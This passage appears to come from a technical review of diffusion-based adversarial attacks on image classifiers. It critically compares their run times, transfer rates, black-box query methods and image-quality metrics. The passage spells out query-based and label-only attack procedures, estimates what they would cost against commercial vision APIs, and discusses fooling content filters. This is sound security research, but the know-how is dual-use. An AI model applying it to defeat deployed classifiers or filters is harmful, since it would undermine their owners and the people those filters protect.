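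The gap between Du and colleagues' attack and that of Kang and colleagues is less certain. The published figures differ by about one point, and the gap is large only when Du and colleagues rerun the older attack under their own test procedure. They say that some earlier tests stopped at the first random purification that failed, which counts a lucky failure as a successful attack. They instead save the final image, purify it many times and use the average prediction. Under that test, the older attack became weaker as the number of purifications rose, while theirs became stronger. This fits their explanation, although it would be more convincing if another team had repeated the comparison.

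A random defence can therefore look stronger than it is because the attacker's gradient is poor, or weaker because the test counts attacks that succeed by luck. Even exact gradients don't help much if the attack stops early. *ADBM* criticises an earlier checkpointing attack on DiffPure for using too few iterations or random samples.

Such economies save time. With a 100-step purifier, checkpointing takes about 300 network passes for one gradient. Averaging over 20 random purifications raises this to 6,000 passes per PGD step, so 100 steps take 600,000 passes for a single image. Even a full gradient may not be enough against a random purifier. Researchers trying to protect photographs from being used to train a generator tested such an attack, using DDIM sampling to limit memory, and reported that it was not effective.

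The same caution applies to unrestricted attacks that researchers test against DiffPure without adapting them to it. Instruct2Attack, for example, became much more effective against DiffPure once Liu and colleagues adapted it to the defence.

### Run times

Run times depend on the graphics card, the settings and who ran the code, so times from different papers can't be compared directly. Dai and colleagues give times for their ImageNet attacks but do not name their hardware. They ran DiffAttack from its official code and wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser. Yuhang Chen and colleagues timed their query-based attack and six transfer attacks on two Nvidia cards, an L40 and an RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell. Their times exclude model loading but include the preparation that ACA and APA need for each photograph. The table shows seconds per image, with ResNet-50 as the victim or surrogate in the last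 two columns.

| Attack | Dai and colleagues, unnamed hardware | L40 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.5 | | |
| GAN attack of Song and colleagues, with BigGAN | 11.2 | | |
| AdvDiff | 9.2 | | |
| AdvDiffuser | 38.6 | | |
| DiffAttack | 28.2 | 18.3 | 10.9 |
| ACA | | 115.3 | 63.2 |
| APA, ACA's gradient shortcut | | 87.3 | 47.8 |
| APA, full gradients | | 82.9 | 46.6 |
| NatADiff | | 90.3 | 41.4 |
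| Query-based attack, up to 360 queries | | 10.3 | 6.5 |

The same attack took 1.6 to 2.2 times as long on the L40 as on the Blackwell card. AdvDiff took 9.2 seconds and the GAN attack took 11.2, a smaller difference that doesn't establish much. Dai and colleagues write in their limitations that diffusion attacks are slower than GAN attacks, which contradicts their own table.

AdvDiff's 9.2 seconds also looks low for the amount of work. Five runs of 200 steps, with two noise predictions per step for classifier-free guidance, require 2,000 predictions, which leaves less than 5 milliseconds for each. ACA's search needed about 1,100 predictions and took 65 seconds on an Nvidia A100, or about 60 milliseconds per prediction. AdvDiff does not backpropagate through the denoiser, and its latent diffusion model may be smaller than Stable Diffusion, but a twelvefold difference in time per prediction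 suggests that the 9.2 seconds is an average over a batch of images or covers fewer than five runs.

DiffAttack is the only method in both sets of timings, so any comparison between them depends on it alone. If both teams ran it with the same settings, Dai and colleagues' hardware was about 1.5 times slower than an L40. AdvDiff would then take around 6 seconds on an L40, making it faster than the query-based attack.

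In ACA's own timings, each image took 125 seconds on the A100, with 60 spent inverting the photograph and tuning the embeddings and 65 on the search. NCF took 10.5 seconds on the same card. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues estimated that a sampler with 20 times fewer steps could cut ACA's time to about 6 seconds, but results with SCA suggest that the gradient shortcut would then need replacing too. Computing exact gradients with checkpointing would lengthen ACA's search from 65 seconds to about three minutes, again assuming that backward and forward passes take equal time.

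Pan and colleagues probably copied the ACA time in their comparison with SCA from the original ACA paper instead of measuring it again, since the two times match to the hundredth of a second.

APA's results suggest that a short path with exact gradients can be a better use of time than a long path with a poor approximation. The full-gradient version took slightly less time than the shortcut version on both cards and transferred better. Both times include fine-tuning on the photograph, which may account for much of the total. However, the full-gradient version produced worse images, with an FID of 72.0 against 65.2 for the shortcut version in Yuhang Chen and colleagues' tests.

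The same choice arises in the query-based attack, which uses no gradients. It inverts a photograph by 5 steps and can query the victim classifier up to 360 times. At each step, the standard version decodes the current latent without denoising it further, queries the classifier, updates the latent and moves on, so apart from the inversion it needs only 10 noise predictions. A second version changes only the starting latent and runs all the remaining steps before every query, which takes up to 3,600 predictions.

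On the Blackwell card with ResNet-50 as the victim, the alternating version took 6.4 seconds per image and the second version took 39.8. The alternating version was also the stronger attack, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 21.8%, compared with 34.5% for the second version, though the second had a slightly better FID (58.6 against 59.7). When Yuhang Chen and colleagues adjusted the size of the changes so that both versions left about 35% accuracy, the alternating version took 11.6 seconds on an L40 and the second took 56.4. Judging the finished image for every query is more accurate, but for the same number of queries, checking and correcting an unfinished image at each step worked better.

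## Fooling a classifier whose gradients are hidden

Computing the gradients in the previous section requires the victim classifier's weights, which the owner of a commercial classifier normally keeps private. Without them, the attacker must rely on transfer from a surrogate or query the victim during denoising. Transfer works only to the extent that the two classifiers make the same mistakes. Queries let the attacker fit the image to the victim, but they cost money and work only if the victim's outputs are informative.

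### How well guided images transfer

Dai and colleagues tested the images they had made against ResNet50 on four classifiers that the attack had not used. The table shows the percentage that each classifier mislabelled.

| Classifier | AdvDiff | AdvDiff, untargeted | DiffAttack | GAN attack of Song and colleagues, with BigGAN | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 20.5 | 52.0 | 21.1 | 30.8 | 32.5 |
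| Inception-v3 | 14.9 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 35.3 | 38.6 |
| ViT-B | 17.8 | 36.0 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| BEiT | 78.8 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 69.4 | 45.3 |

AdvDiff fools ResNet50 almost every time, but its images fooled ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, in only 20.5% of cases. AutoAttack, which makes small pixel changes, fooled ResNet-152 more often. The untargeted version of AdvDiff reached 52.0%, with some loss of image quality. A plausible reason is that a targeted attack exploits features specific to how ResNet50 recognizes the target class, while lowering the true class's probability damages features that other classifiers also use.

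The BEiT row is a poor measure of transfer because BEiT probably mislabels many generated pictures without any attack. When Dai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on pictures from the diffusion model, BEiT mislabelled 45.3% of the results, while ViT-B mislabelled 9.3%.

The same problem seems to affect the transfer results of Collins and colleagues. Besides NatADiff, they tested AdvDiff-style guidance toward random wrong classes, using Stable Diffusion to generate the pictures. The attack's success rate, averaged over the eight classifiers other than the surrogate, was 31.4% with ResNet-50 as surrogate, 34.5% with Inception-v3 and 34.2% with the transformer ViT-H. Such similar rates from such different surrogates suggest that classifiers would mislabel close to a third of the pictures even without the adversarial guidance. Some class names are ambiguous prompts. "Crane", for example, can mean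 a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each.

With ResNet-50 as surrogate, NatADiff's transfer rate was 51.8% for random target classes and 64.3% when the target was the class with the most similar name. ACA and DiffAttack, which edit photographs, reached 49.6% and 41.6%. The same classifiers mislabelled only 5.7% of the unaltered photographs, but they would probably mislabel far more of NatADiff's generated pictures even without an attack. NatADiff's lead may therefore come largely from its pictures being harder to classify in the first place.

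The attack's success also depends on the classifier. ViT-H, the largest network in the test, mislabelled 45.3% of NatADiff's images with similar-name targets, while the other seven networks mislabelled between 64% and 72%.

APA and NatADiff both transfer better to other classifiers when they average the classifier's gradient over transformed copies of the image, a traditional technique for raising transfer. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) therefore overstates the problem when it calls diffusion attacks inherently incompatible with such techniques.

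### Transfer attacks on a common test

Yuhang Chen and colleagues ran the main transfer attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The victims were the eleven classifiers on which Jianqi Chen and colleagues had tested DiffAttack. For each victim, Yuhang Chen's team averaged the remaining accuracy over all the other models that served as surrogates. The table shows the mean of these averages across the victims.

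| Attack | Remaining accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| NCF | 58.4 | 67.6 |
| S2I-FGSM | 41.9 | 77.2 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4 | 65.4 |
| ACA | 38.6 | 64.8 |
| NatADiff | 34.3 | 66.1 |
| APA, gradient shortcut | 28.0 | 65.2 |
| APA, full gradients | 17.7 | 72.0 |

APA with full gradients is by far the strongest attack here, but it has the worst FID of the unrestricted attacks. DiffAttack is only 2.5 points stronger than the pixel attack S2I-FGSM, so its advantage is mainly in image quality.

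Yuhang Chen and colleagues ran these baselines themselves to compare them with their own attack, and their paper is a new preprint that other teams have had little time to check. Two of the figures are close to earlier ones. In DiffAttack's original experiments, the six surrogates listed above left an average accuracy of 40.7%, compared with 39.4% here. In the experiments of Collins and colleagues, NatADiff with similar-name targets left 35.7%, compared with 34.3% here, although the victims were different.

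An average over surrogates understates how well the best available transfer attack works. DiffAttack, for example, transferred far better from ConvNeXt than from Inception-v3. An attacker could test several surrogates against classifiers on their own computer and keep the best one, or combine two, which also helped DiffAttack considerably.

### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

Yuhang Chen and colleagues' own attack uses no surrogate. It needs the victim's output probabilities and works as follows:

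1. It inverts the photograph by 5 steps, as DiffAttack does.
2. It decodes slightly altered versions of the noisy latent, sends them to the victim, and uses the probabilities to update the latent.
3. It takes one denoising step towards the true class and updates the latent again, repeating this until the image is finished.

This makes six updates, each with up to 60 or 120 queries, for a maximum of 360 or 720 queries per image. The aim of each update is to raise $S(x)=\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$, where $y_a$ is the class that the victim currently ranks highest apart from the true one. The attack can't compute the gradient of $S$, so it estimates it from random trials. The best of the six estimation methods in the paper, ZOsignSGD, draws 30 random directions $u_k$ and computes

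$$\hat g=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{k=1}^{30}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{\eta}\,u_k,\qquad \eta=0.05$$

Directions that raise the score get positive weight, and those that lower it get negative weight. Suppose the latent has two entries and the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is $(2,-1)$.

- Trying $u_1=(1,\,0.5)$ raises $S$ by 0.075, a slope of 1.5, which contributes $(1.5,\,0.75)$.
- Trying $u_2=(-0.5,\,1)$ lowers $S$ by 0.1, a slope of −2, which contributes $(1,\,-2)$.

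The average is $(1.25,\,-0.625)$, which has the right signs. The attack then moves each entry by 0.05 in the direction of the average's sign for that entry, staying within 0.1 of where the update began.

Real latents have thousands of entries, so 30 directions give only a rough estimate. With 3,000 entries, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be about 0.1. The attack can still work because it changes every entry at once, and the small gains add up. Working on the latent instead of the image also helps, since a 224 by 224 pixel colour image has about 150,000 values.

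The comparison of estimation methods supports this explanation. At 720 queries, the four methods that change the whole latent in each query left the classifier with 12.1% to 16.7% accuracy. Square Attack, which changes a random square window, left it with 24.1%, and SimBA, which changes one entry at a time, left it with 70.8%.

### Adding guidance from the prompt

Each update stops as soon as the victim mislabels the decoded latent, but later denoising steps can undo the error. Yuhang Chen and colleagues show this on a toy problem with three clusters of points, where the query-based updates alone fooled the victim in 10 of 100 runs because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. They propose two ways to make the denoising itself help the attack.

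Adaptive-target guidance adds a push towards the victim's runner-up class $y_a$ to the usual guidance towards the true class $y$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+2.5\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)]+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y_a)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)]$$

The diffusion model supplies the extra term, so this takes only one more query per denoising step, which finds the runner-up. Target-search guidance keeps the original prompt but searches for a small shift in its embedding that raises $S$ for the clean-image estimate. It also estimates the direction of the shift from random trials, which takes up to 61 more queries per step.

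The table shows the results with ZOsignSGD, averaged over the eleven victims.

| Guidance | Most queries per image | Remaining accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Runner-up class, $s=1.5$ | 365 | 14.6 | 62.8 |
| Runner-up class, $s=2.5$ | 365 | 11.7 | 67.5 |
| Search near the prompt | 665 | 15.4 | 60.1 |
| None | 720 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| Runner-up class, $s=1.5$ | 725 | 7.9 | 63.0 |
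| Runner-up class, $s=2.5$ | 725 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

With 360 queries and no guidance, the attack is weaker than APA with full gradients. With 720 queries it is stronger, and its FID of 59.6 is close to the 57.8 of the unaltered photographs. Its images also stay closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.107, compared with 0.220 for APA and 0.143 for DiffAttack. Its advantage over APA varies by classifier. The query-based attack reduced Mixer-L's accuracy to 4.5%, compared with 19.5% for APA, but APA was slightly stronger on Swin-B, reducing accuracy to 21.2% compared with 22.4% for the query-based attack.

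Runner-up guidance strengthens the attack with almost no extra queries, but at $s=2.5$ its FID is worse than those of DiffAttack and ACA. It can also add features of the competing class, as Yuhang Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the victim classifier's "errors" may be partly justified. Prompt search avoids most of the loss in quality. With ZOsignSGD, though, it is a poor use of queries, since 665 queries with prompt search left the victim with 15.4% accuracy and 720 without it left 12.1%. Prompt search helped the weaker estimation methods more. Under SimBA, the victim's accuracy was 55.0% with prompt search and 70.8% when the extra queries were used on the latent instead.

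An ablation with 60 queries per update shows how much each part contributes:

| Parts used | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ViT-B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent updates only | 20.8 | 24.0 |
| Runner-up guidance only, $s=1.5$ | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| Prompt search only | 67.9 | 76.7 |
| Latent updates and runner-up guidance | 14.2 | 17.3 |
| Latent updates and prompt search | 13.9 | 18.7 |

Most of the attack's strength comes from the latent updates. Steering the denoiser towards another class does little by itself to fool a classifier, at least over five steps close to the clean image.

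Without guidance, raising the number of queries per update from 30 to 240 (up to 1,440 per image) lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-50 and ViT-B from 53.9% to 7.4%. The choice of random directions mattered much less. Over three random seeds, the standard deviation of the average accuracy was at most 0.3 percentage points.

Adversarial training offered little protection. Four adversarially trained networks had 83.2% accuracy on clean images, but 16.5% under APA with full gradients and 9.6% under the unguided attack with 720 queries.

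### Attacks that see only the label

Some systems give a verdict and nothing else. A content filter, for example, may simply accept or reject an upload. Small changes to an image usually leave the label the same, so there is no slope to measure. The exception is at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. HopSkipJumpAttack, an established attack on pixels, uses this by moving along the boundary. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, applied it to the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces. Their method, Latent-HSJA, takes a source photograph to disguise and a target photograph that the classifier already labels as the target person:

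1. It encodes both photographs as latents and starts from the target's.
2. It searches between the current latent and the source's for the point where the label flips.
3. It tries small random changes there, and uses the resulting labels to estimate which way leads deeper into the target's region.
4. It moves that way and returns to step 2, so the face gradually comes to resemble the source.

The classifier gives the image the target's label throughout the attack, so the success rate is always 100%, and the useful measure is how closely the result resembles the source. Na and colleagues attacked a ResNet18 that recognises 307 celebrities. After 1,000 queries, the LPIPS distance from the source was 0.119 for Latent-HSJA and 0.287 for the pixel version. After 20,000 queries, the pixel version was closer, at 0.029 against 0.049. The comparison slightly favours the GAN because it measures distance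 from the GAN's reconstruction of the source rather than from the original photograph. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) criticises these reconstruction errors and the method's need for a generator specific to the subject, such as faces.

A diffusion model trained on all kinds of pictures removes the need for a specialised generator. Yuhang Chen and colleagues reran Latent-HSJA on diffusion latents, with ResNet-50 as the victim:

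| Attack | Queries | Remaining accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-HSJA | 360 | 37.9 | 67.5 |
| Latent-HSJA | 720 | 39.4 | 66.0 |
| Latent-HSJA | 7,200 | 45.2 | 60.9 |
| Probability-based, no guidance | 360 | 20.8 | 59.6 |
| Probability-based, no guidance | 720 | 10.3 | 59.6 |

Latent-HSJA seems to get weaker with more queries, even though it keeps every image misclassified, because the images are saved in 8 bits. This rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, which can be enough to restore the original label of an image lying exactly on the decision boundary. More queries bring the image closer to the original but leave it on the boundary, so many images revert. Stopping slightly short of the boundary would presumably fix much of this, but the image would be less faithful to the original. The table therefore overstates how much an attacker loses by seeing only labels.

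AdvDiffEdit, the method in Wang and Cullina's *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026), uses random search instead of following the decision boundary. It adds noise to the photograph's latent, trying up to 50 random draws and checking the clean-image estimate for each with one query. It keeps the first draw whose estimate the classifier mislabels. It then makes small random changes to that noise, accepting a change only if the image moves closer to the original and the classifier still mislabels it. Finally, it denoises fully and checks the label again.

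Full denoising can undo the misclassification, so AdvDiffEdit makes up to five passes. It starts with noise at 30% of the schedule. If a pass finds a suitable draw but denoising undoes the misclassification, it reduces the noise towards 20%. If no draw works, it increases the noise. With 50 queries for each refinement, the search should take roughly 500 queries at most.

Wang and Cullina justify the smaller noise levels with a simple bound. If the clean-image estimate lies beyond the decision boundary by more than the largest possible gap between the estimate and the finished image, the finished image will be misclassified too. They assume this gap shrinks as the noise does. However, the refinement step moves the image back towards the original, which tends to reduce its distance past the boundary, and the attacker can't measure that distance from the classifier's yes-or-no answers.

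AdvDiffEdit's images also fool classifiers they weren't made against. Images that Wang and Cullina made by querying the transformer Swin-B fooled three other classifiers 64.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.2% for DiffAttack, which had access to Swin-B's gradients. AdvDiffEdit's FID was worse, at 74.7 against 65.2. When the images were made against MobileNet-v2 instead, DiffAttack transferred better, at 67.3% to 61.4%. AdvDiffEdit can match a gradient attack's transfer without using gradients probably because noising and denoising changes the whole image, which makes it harder for any classifier to recognize.

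### What real services return

Whether an attacker can get probabilities depends on the service. Na and colleagues reported in 2022 that Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision returned only the labels with the highest confidence scores, and that Clarifai's celebrity recogniser returned one name and its probability for each face. The face comparison services Face++ and Aliyun return a confidence from 0 to 100. Confidence scores are therefore fairly common, but an attacker can't count on getting a probability for every class.

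The attack by Yuhang Chen and colleagues needs the probability of the runner-up class, which a service that lists its top few labels would usually provide. If the service returned only the winning label and its probability, the attacker could try to lower that probability instead, although the experiments do not test this. Rounding would be a more serious obstacle. A service that rounds to two decimals would report a runner-up probability of 0.004 as 0.00, erasing the small differences that the estimate depends on.

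The queries cost little. Na and colleagues give a price of $0.001 per query for Clarifai, so 720 queries cost 72 cents and 20,000 cost $20. But hundreds of nearly identical images from one account could attract attention, and a service can limit how many it accepts. Na and colleagues had Clarifai's permission for their test. Over five pairs of celebrities, with about 20,000 queries each, the average LPIPS distance was 0.125, more than twice the distance on their own classifier. Clarifai's service recognises over 10,000 people, which makes the targeted attack harder.

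A transfer attack avoids all of these limits, but it needs a surrogate that resembles the victim. In the ImageNet tests above, surrogates and victims share the same 1,000 labels and most of their training data. Transfer rates may be lower against a commercial classifier trained on private photographs with a different set of labels.

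## Whether image quality improves on GAN-based attacks

Researchers also turned to diffusion models because they expected them to produce better-looking images than GAN attacks do. Xinquan Chen and colleagues tested this with AdvDiffuser, and Dai and colleagues with AdvDiff, both against the GAN attack of Song and colleagues.

Xinquan Chen and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the gender classifier that Song's team had adversarially trained. The classifier labels 97.3% of ordinary faces correctly and 76.5% under a 50-step PGD attack with pixel changes of up to 8/255. AdvDiffuser generated its faces from noise, without a reference photograph.

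| Measure | GAN attack, with AC-GAN | AdvDiffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 91.1% | 99.1% |
| FID | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| Seconds per image | 23.6 | 12.8 |

AdvDiffuser did better on all three measures, so its lower FID did not come from a weaker attack. In randomly chosen samples, some AC-GAN faces were incoherent. However, the comparison does not include FID for the faces each generator makes without an attack. AC-GAN dates from 2017, and its ordinary faces may already have been much worse than the diffusion model's.

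Dai and colleagues measured the unattacked generators on ImageNet. Their GAN baseline used BigGAN, a much stronger generator than AC-GAN. The attacked BigGAN images had an FID of 25.4, compared with 16.2 for AdvDiff, and an Inception Score of 129.4, compared with 343.8.

The Inception Score needs no real photographs for comparison. It uses the label probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ that the Inception-v3 classifier gives to each image, and their average over the whole set, $p(y)$:

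$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

The Inception Score is high when Inception-v3 is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. Its maximum is the number of classes, 1,000 for ImageNet. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and Inception-v3 gives each image a probability of 0.9 for one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The score is then 5.8, and it falls to 1.7 if the 0.9 drops to 0.5.

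### How much of the gap comes from the generator

An attacked image can look bad because the attack damaged it or because the generator was already poor. Dai and colleagues' figures can be used to roughly separate the two causes. In the table, "before" means the generator's ordinary images and "after" means the attacked ones. All four diffusion attacks started from the same latent diffusion model.

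| Attack | FID before | FID after | Inception Score before | Inception Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN attack, with SAGAN | 41.9 | 52.8 | 26.7 | 12.5 |
| GAN attack, with BigGAN | 19.3 | 25.4 | 250.3 | 129.4 |
| AdvDiff | 12.3 | 16.2 | 385.5 | 343.8 |
| DiffAttack | 12.3 | 20.5 | 385.5 | 264.3 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 12.3 | 22.8 | 385.5 | 220.8 |
| AdvDiffuser | 12.3 | 26.8 | 385.5 | 206.8 |

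AdvDiff's FID is 9.2 points lower (better) than the BigGAN attack's, but the diffusion model's FID was already 7.0 points lower than BigGAN's before either attack. Both attacks raised FID by nearly a third, so the relative gap comes entirely from the generators. Dai and colleagues describe the FIDs as similar and base their case for better quality on the Inception Score, which fell by 48% for BigGAN and about a tenth for AdvDiff.

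The other diffusion attacks did worse. AdvDiffuser's FID of 26.8 is higher than that of the BigGAN attack, even though it started with a much better generator. It added 14.5 points to the diffusion model's FID, untargeted AdvDiff added 10.5 and DiffAttack 8.2, while the GAN attack added 6.1 to BigGAN's. Only the targeted version of AdvDiff added less, at 3.9. (The AdvDiffuser figures come from Dai and colleagues' reimplementation.)

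Targeted AdvDiff may also be the wrong version to compare with the GAN attack. Dai and colleagues write the GAN attack's objective as raising the classifier's loss on the true label, which makes it untargeted. If they ran it that way, the closest match is untargeted AdvDiff, whose FID is only 2.6 points better than the BigGAN attack's.

These results do not support a general claim that attacks damage diffusion images less than GAN images. Dai and colleagues argue that GANs handle altered noise vectors badly. Their argument fits the results for AdvDiff but not those for the other diffusion attacks.

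It matters less to an attacker whether the better images come from the attack method or the underlying generator. AdvDiff's attacked images scored better than BigGAN's unattacked ones on both FID (16.2 against 19.3) and Inception Score (343.8 against 250.3), and diffusion models keep improving. The AdvDiff supplement attributes image quality largely to the underlying diffusion model and shows better pictures from Stable Diffusion. By the same reasoning, a better GAN would narrow the gap, so a diffusion attack does not automatically produce better images than a GAN attack.

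### Why the Inception Score exaggerates the damage

AdvDiff's best result is its Inception Score, but an attack can lower this score without making the images look any worse. The score is computed with Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, so it can fall when an attack on ResNet50 partly transfers to Inception-v3. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that transfer heavily affects the score. Their BigGAN images fooled Inception-v3 more than twice as often as AdvDiff's did, so transfer probably explains part of the fall in BigGAN's score.

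Transfer to Inception-v3 does not fully explain the drop in score. DiffAttack's images fooled Inception-v3 more than twice as often as AdvDiffuser's, but their score fell by only 31%, compared with 46% for AdvDiffuser. One reason is that the score ignores whether a label is correct. An image that Inception-v3 confidently mislabels counts as much as one it confidently labels correctly, while an image it classifies with low confidence lowers the score.

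FID uses the same network's internal features and has a similar problem. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) attacked both measures in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*. They ran 100 PGD steps on each ImageNet photograph to push its Inception-v3 features away from their original position, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. People could not see the difference, but the FID between the altered photographs and the originals was about 7,900. A similar attack lowered the Inception Score from 250.7 to 2.9. They also made images of random noise whose features matched those of real photographs, with an FID of 1.05.

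These are worst cases, because Alfarra and colleagues targeted Inception-v3 itself, while Dai and colleagues targeted ResNet50. But Dai and colleagues' results show a milder version of the effect. When they ran AutoAttack on pictures from the diffusion model, FID rose from 12.3 to 26.5, which is as bad as AdvDiffuser and slightly worse than the BigGAN attack, even though the changes are hard to see in most pictures.

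Alfarra and colleagues also attacked the latent space of StyleGAN2, a newer GAN. Afterward, a set of faces with obvious artifacts got a better FID score than a set of much more realistic ones. They propose replacing Inception-v3 with an adversarially trained version, which they found harder to manipulate. That version would suit comparisons between attacks, but neither AdvDiff nor AdvDiffuser uses it in its comparison with GANs.

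FID's choice of features may also put diffusion models at a disadvantage. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 measures with human judgments and found that FID does not reflect how realistic people find the best diffusion images. It recommends using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. People may therefore see a larger lead for the diffusion model over BigGAN than FID suggests. That would strengthen the case for diffusion images in general, but it would not show that attacks damage them less than GAN images.

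### Why FIDs from different papers do not compare

Small samples raise FID, which is why even the 1,000 untouched photographs in Yuhang Chen and colleagues' tests scored 57.8. By these scores, real photographs would look worse than the attacked BigGAN images, which scored 25.4.

The high figure comes from estimating about two million numbers from only 1,000 images. FID uses the mean of each of Inception-v3's 2,048 features and the covariance of every pair, and most of these estimates are poor with so few images. Because FID is a distance and can't be negative, the errors tend to increase it instead of cancelling out.

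*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score* reports that this error grows linearly with $1/N$ for $N$ images. In eight matched tests of diffusion samplers in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), using 25,000 images instead of 50,000 raised FID by 0.66 on average. If the linear relationship held at every sample size, the error would be about 0.66 at 50,000 images, 3.3 at 10,000 and 33 at 1,000.

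The order of the samplers stayed the same in those eight tests, so a small sample does not change the ranking if every set has the same bias. Comparing a GAN with a diffusion model is riskier. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) reports that the slope of the line varies considerably between generators, and that two GANs with identical architectures swapped ranks as the number of images changed. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives examples in which the worse of two models usually gets the better FID when both are scored on the same number of samples, and proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a review, reports that different image-resizing functions can produce very different FIDs for the same images.

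Reported FIDs for DiffAttack vary widely. Dai and colleagues reported 20.5, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reported 49.0 with ResNet-50 as surrogate, the original DiffAttack experiments gave 62.6 with the same surrogate, and Yuhang Chen and colleagues reported 65.4 averaged over surrogates. The BigGAN attack's 25.4 comes from a different test than the 65.4, so the gap between them doesn't show that the GAN attack produces better images.

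The rise in FID over unattacked images seems to vary less between tests than the FID itself. DiffAttack added 8.2 points in Dai and colleagues' test and 7.6 in Yuhang Chen's. The close match may be partly chance, since this is only one pair of figures, and one test started from generated images and the other from photographs.

Dai and colleagues do not state how many images they used, so sampling error could affect comparisons even within their table. If it added 10 points to every FID, removing it would leave a rise from 9.3 to 15.4 (66%) for the BigGAN attack and from 2.3 to 6.2 (170%) for AdvDiff. The percentage rises would no longer be equal, and AdvDiff would do more damage in proportion. The rises in points would still be 6.1 and 3.9, provided that the error was the same for both generators. The comparison in points is therefore safer, and it gives AdvDiff a modest advantage of 2.2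 points.

### LPIPS and SSIM on images made from scratch

For an image made from noise, LPIPS and SSIM scores depend on which reference image the researchers choose. In Yuhang Chen and colleagues' tests, NatADiff had an LPIPS of 0.738 and an SSIM of 0.179, far worse than any other attack. But the tests compared each generated image with an unrelated photograph of the same class, and two good photographs of different goldfish would also score badly on that comparison.

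For a generated image, a sensible reference is the picture that the same starting noise gives without the attack. The distance between the two would show how much the attack changed the image, separately from the generator's quality. Dai and colleagues report LPIPS and SSIM for their attacks but do not explain what they used as the reference. They also report two measures that need no reference. BRISQUE measures how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs (lower is better), and TReS is a network that predicts quality ratings (higher is better).

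| Attack | LPIPS | SSIM | BRISQUE | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.72 | 0.21 | 34.4 | 69.8 |
| GAN attack, with BigGAN | 0.50 | 0.32 | 19.4 | 80.3 |
| AdvDiffuser | 0.21 | 0.84 | 18.9 | 75.6 |
| DiffAttack | 0.15 | 0.75 | 22.6 | 67.8 |
| AdvDiff | 0.03 | 0.96 | 18.1 | 82.1 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 0.14 | 0.85 | 16.2 | 76.8 |

AdvDiff's LPIPS of 0.03 would be strong evidence that the attack changes images only slightly if it was measured against the unattacked version of the same picture. The AutoAttack row makes it uncertain whether it was. AutoAttack changed each pixel by at most 8/255, so its images should be very similar to the originals, but its scores are close to those NatADiff gets for unrelated pictures. Either AutoAttack's images were compared with different pictures or the row contains an error, and both possibilities cast doubt on the other rows.

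Even with the right reference, the BigGAN attack's LPIPS of 0.50 would not show that its images look poor, because moving a GAN's noise vector can turn one mushroom into another that looks just as real. Scores on the two no-reference measures suggest that this often happened. The BigGAN attack is close to AdvDiff on BRISQUE and beats every diffusion attack except targeted AdvDiff on TReS. Dai and colleagues interpret the contrast between these scores and the LPIPS as a sign that many of the GAN images had changed class, which is a separate fault from low visual quality.

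### Newer GANs and independent tests

SAGAN, BigGAN and the attack that Dai and colleagues applied to them all date from 2018. Later GAN attacks address some of the weaknesses that Dai and colleagues criticise. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) fine-tunes BigGAN so that its ordinary outputs fool ResNet-152, so the attacker doesn't need to feed the generator noise vectors unlike those it was trained on. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses StyleGAN, which has separate inputs for style and for fine random detail, so an attacker can alter the fine detail without changing the picture's composition. Na and colleagues used StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2, for their query-based attack.

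None of these attacks appears in the AdvDiff or AdvDiffuser comparisons, possibly because StyleGAN models usually cover a single subject, such as faces or cars, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. But the fine-tuned BigGAN generates ImageNet classes and would have been a natural baseline. Yuhang Chen and colleagues reran Na and colleagues' attack with diffusion latents, so their test compares search methods, not generators.

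No comparison of diffusion and GAN attacks on objects and scenes appears to include these newer GAN attacks, or to come from a team without its own diffusion attack to promote. Studies of face recognition do include newer GANs. This matters because the strength of a GAN baseline depends heavily on who runs it. For example, Song and colleagues' attack on BigGAN worked far better for Dai and colleagues than for Lin and colleagues. An independent test would need to tune both kinds of attack to the same success rate, use the same large number of images for each, and measure the generators' image quality before and after the attack.

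## Whether the image still shows its original class

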